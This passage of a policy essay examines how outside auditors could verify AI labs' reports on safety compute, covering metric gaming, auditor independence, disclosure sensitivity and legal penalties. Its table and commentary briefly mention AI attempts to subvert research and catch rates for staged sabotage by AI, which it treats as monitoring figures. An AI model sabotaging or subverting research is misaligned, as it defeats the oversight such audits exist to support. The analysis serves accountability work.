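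Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a second technique, a cryptographic method for proving which model produced a response. A company first commits to a particular model, then attaches a proof to each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be one of a set of tools for verifying limits on AI development. An auditor might use them to confirm that a lab was serving the model it had declared. The proofs wouldn't reveal responses that the lab never declared, so the auditor would still need the chip inventory.

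Tools for verifying AI workloads are not yet ready for use, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview whose author says he is not an expert. For now, auditors have to rely mainly on documents, interviews and access to the lab's systems.

### When an honest figure becomes a target

A figure can become misleading even if nobody lies. Once a regulator sets a minimum or a manager rewards staff for a higher number, people look for the easiest way to raise it. A measure tends to become less reliable when people treat it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Dean and Larsen think that mislabelled research and the use of outside compute could both grow in this way without explicit deception. They recommend that each report state that the company is doing neither, which would require someone to check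 before signing it.

Relabelling often starts with a project that has two true descriptions. Making a model's written reasoning clearer, for example, may help people monitor the model and also help it solve problems. If safety projects get chips sooner, the team will describe its work as safety research. To detect this, a lab can report how much compute changed category while the team and the code stayed the same. If safety's share of compute rises from 6% to 9%, but 2.5 of those three percentage points come from projects that were categorized as capabilities the quarter before, the real increase is half a point.

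The AI Futures Project proposes requiring a lab to publish the code and results from any compute it counts towards a minimum for safety research. It thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, partly because the company knows so much more about the work. Publication would make the distinction matter less, because a company that counted capabilities research as safety research would pay for the chips and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum might start at 5% of compute and rise to 25% if the arrangement worked. However, researchers might avoid using the lab's real training code in safety experiments, since publication would reveal it, and the experiments would then be less relevant to the models that matter. The proposal therefore allows auditors to approve exceptions.

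A lab can easily meet a target for evaluation compute with tests that take little effort, such as the same automated test run a hundred times. Repeating a test helps find rare behaviour, but eventually it uses compute without finding anything new. The lab should therefore report its total evaluation compute beside the number of planted problems that its tests find. If the compute rises fivefold and the tests still find 12 of 20 planted problems, the extra compute has added very little. The auditor should choose new problems each time, or staff will adjust the tests to find the old ones.

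A target for the review rate encourages reviewers to approve changes without reading them. Submitting deliberately faulty changes and measuring what share reviewers reject would reveal this. Suppose a lab raises its review rate from 80% to 95%, but its hurried reviewers now reject 40% of the faulty changes they see, down from 60%. The lab then catches 38% of all faulty changes, down from 48%, even though its reported review rate has risen.

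The second figure can become a target as well. Managers can reduce this risk by keeping the figure out of bonuses and performance reviews, and an auditor can wait until the reporting period has ended before choosing which extra figures to calculate.

### Who pays the auditor and who grants access

An auditor whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, because the lab might not renew the contract. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put similar pressure on outside experts who would estimate how much risk a company is running, and it thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist. It proposes that governments require several assessors and average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. No company could then gain by picking the most lenient assessor.

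The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on compute would apply equally to all companies. For the same reason, an audit of compute shares is easier to defend than an assessment of risk, because another auditor can repeat the count. Hadfield and Clark (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, propose that governments license private organisations to do the checking and require developers to submit to it.

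Access matters as much as money. Brundage and colleagues (2026) define four AI assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). Bodkin and colleagues explain that auditors at AAL-2 and above need deep access, for months at a time, to the company's governance, security and safety processes as well as its systems. They can also interview staff about how those processes work in practice. An auditor would need at least this much access to check a compute disclosure, because often only the people who ran a job can explain its purpose.

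Weaker forms of assurance already exist. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets basic conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It doesn't require access to the software code, the development process or the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found certain management processes in place, but it is no evidence that a reported compute share is correct.

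Both companies have gone further and committed to embedding outside auditors with meaningful internal access. The outside reviews so far have been narrower. Neither METR's 11 weeks of access at Anthropic nor Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI was meant to audit compute figures. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's assessment, which shows that an auditor with access may still be unable to explain its conclusions to the public.

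Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The commitments are voluntary, and whether the auditors check compute or staff figures will depend on their contracts.

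A lab can withdraw voluntary access, and the fear of losing it may influence an auditor long before that happens. A fixed term that neither side can end early would help. It would also help to publish the main contract terms, including who pays, how long the work lasts, who can end it and who decides on redactions. The auditor should also list every request for data that the lab refused, because a report with no unresolved discrepancies means much less if the lab turned down ten requests.

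Bodkin and colleagues add safeguards to keep auditors from becoming too close to the people they examine. New auditors would periodically take over a team's audits, and anyone who had worked on or supervised a project would not help audit it. If no regulator required the audits, an accrediting body or a team inside the company could act as the review board that oversees the auditors, though an internal team would depend on the company it was helping to check.

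### Which figures can be public

Publication lets many people look for mistakes, but it can also reveal commercial secrets or security weaknesses. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of each metric they propose. These are some of the ratings that matter most for verification:

| Figure | Sensitivity | What publication could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low | Little that competitors could use |
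| Share of staged sabotage attempts caught | Low to moderate | Which kinds of attack succeed, if the lab breaks the figure down |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | Weaknesses in the lab's oversight |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Specific vulnerabilities |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | High | Strategy and how managers make decisions |

A lab can often publish a total and give the details only to the auditor. For example, the public can judge how good a lab's monitoring is from its overall catch rate for staged sabotage, but an attacker could use a breakdown by method to choose which method to use. Bodkin and colleagues similarly suggest publishing redacted copies of audit reports.

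Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the last two rows of the table, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals protect secrets poorly when there are few companies. Suppose three labs with equal research compute have an average safety share of 6%. A lab that knows its own share is 10% can work out that the other two average 4%. The public still can't tell which lab is doing more.

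Dean and Larsen, by contrast, want each company to publish its own compute allocation. Competitors and the public could then trust a company that said it was slowing down, and other companies might follow its example. Lifland thinks publication is desirable but less essential than the audit. Anthropic published its compute shares for one week in July, which suggests that broad percentages are not too sensitive to release. Descriptions of individual projects are riskier, so a reasonable compromise would be to publish the shares and error rates but give the full project descriptions only to the auditor and the government.

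### What the law requires

None of the three main sets of rules requires a lab to publish how much it spends on safety or verification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and compute, but they don't have to publish the amounts.

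A lab that volunteers a false figure could still break the law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and about how well a large developer is following its own framework. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a lab whose figure was wrong only because its classifier made errors. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, which is about $1 million every 13 minutes. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

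European fines can be much larger. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The rule would cover a reported compute allocation only if the Commission had requested it.

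Dean and Larsen suggest that labs start by including compute disclosure in their SB 53 frameworks. A false report could then count as a false statement about following the framework. But each company writes its own framework and can leave the disclosure out. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a related objection from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

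Dean and Larsen therefore want the disclosures moved as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as regulation with strong penalties or a company's financial reports. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a stock market prospectus, and their losses could far exceed $1 million. But they would have to show that the statement mattered to investors, and a company could argue that an error of two percentage points in its safety share did not matter.
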